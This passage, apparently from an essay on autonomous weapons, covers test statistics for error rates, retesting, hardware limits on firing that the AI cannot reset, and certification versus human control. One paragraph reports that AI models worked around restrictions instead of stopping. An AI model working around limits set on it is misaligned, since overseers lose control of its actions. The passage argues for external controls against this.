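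Even if nothing changes, it takes many tests to show that a weapon's error rate is low. When a weapon makes no errors in n independent tests, the usual 95 percent upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without an error. At one in 10,000, the weapon could still make ten wrongful engagements in the earlier example of a crowded sky with 100,000 tracks. The upper limit applies only to tracks like those in the tests.

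The directive calls for monitoring weapons after fielding, retesting them when they or their surroundings change, and making sure engineers can reprogram them quickly. Retesting and quick reprogramming conflict during a war. If the enemy changes tactics every week and a proper test takes a month, the military must use either old software against new tactics or new software that nobody has fully tested. Narrowing the envelope until the tests are finished would reduce the risk but leave more shots for the crew to decide.

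### Keep the limits outside the model

Limits approved in advance protect people only if the system can't change them. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. If a designer writes "fire no more than four times" into an AI model's instructions, the limit depends on the model's behavior, which it was supposed to guard against.

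A simple separate device can enforce most of the limits. It could hold four electronic permissions to fire, use one up for each shot, and cancel the rest after 30 minutes. The AI could request a shot, but would have no connection that let it issue permissions or reset the clock. Scharre describes a physical version of this idea on Aegis ships, a key-operated switch that prevents the ship's weapons from firing regardless of the software's output.

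A limit on target type is harder to enforce from outside the AI, because something has to recognize the target. A second program could check speed and altitude directly from the radar and block any shot at a target outside the approved range, regardless of the AI's confidence score. This would prevent a shot at a climbing airliner that the AI had misclassified as a low-flying missile. The program would need data from a different sensor to detect a false radar track.

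The separate device can also break. If it blocks fire when it fails, the ship may be defenseless, but if it permits fire, an enemy has a reason to damage the device. For a gun near an air route, blocking is clearly better, provided the crew can still fire by hand.

### Certify the weapon instead?

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, would rather have governments certify autonomous weapons than require human control over each use. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019), she argues that people under stress make too many targeting mistakes for their involvement to guarantee safety. Certification would require rigorous testing to show that a weapon does its job better than people do, but she doubted that the machine vision of the time was reliable enough to pass.

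The accident record supports her first point. Having a human make the decision did not save the airliners, and the supervisors in the automation experiments often missed the machine's errors. Certification also lets people do the work when they have time for it, months before anyone is under attack.

The main objection, found in the Red Cross's position, is that the law of war applies to particular attacks, and the people who plan them have to consider who is near the target that day. A certificate can't replace that judgment. It also can't provide one error rate that holds everywhere, because traffic and enemy tactics change.

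Cummings's proposal is still compatible with an envelope, and may need one. Aviation regulators certify an airliner for stated speeds, weights and conditions, and the crew has to keep it within them. A certificate for a weapon would have to name the targets and settings that the tests covered, and the envelope could restrict the weapon to those. A captain might learn from the certificate that the weapon misidentifies fewer than one track in 10,000 over open ocean, but would still have to find out whether an airliner was due in the next half hour.
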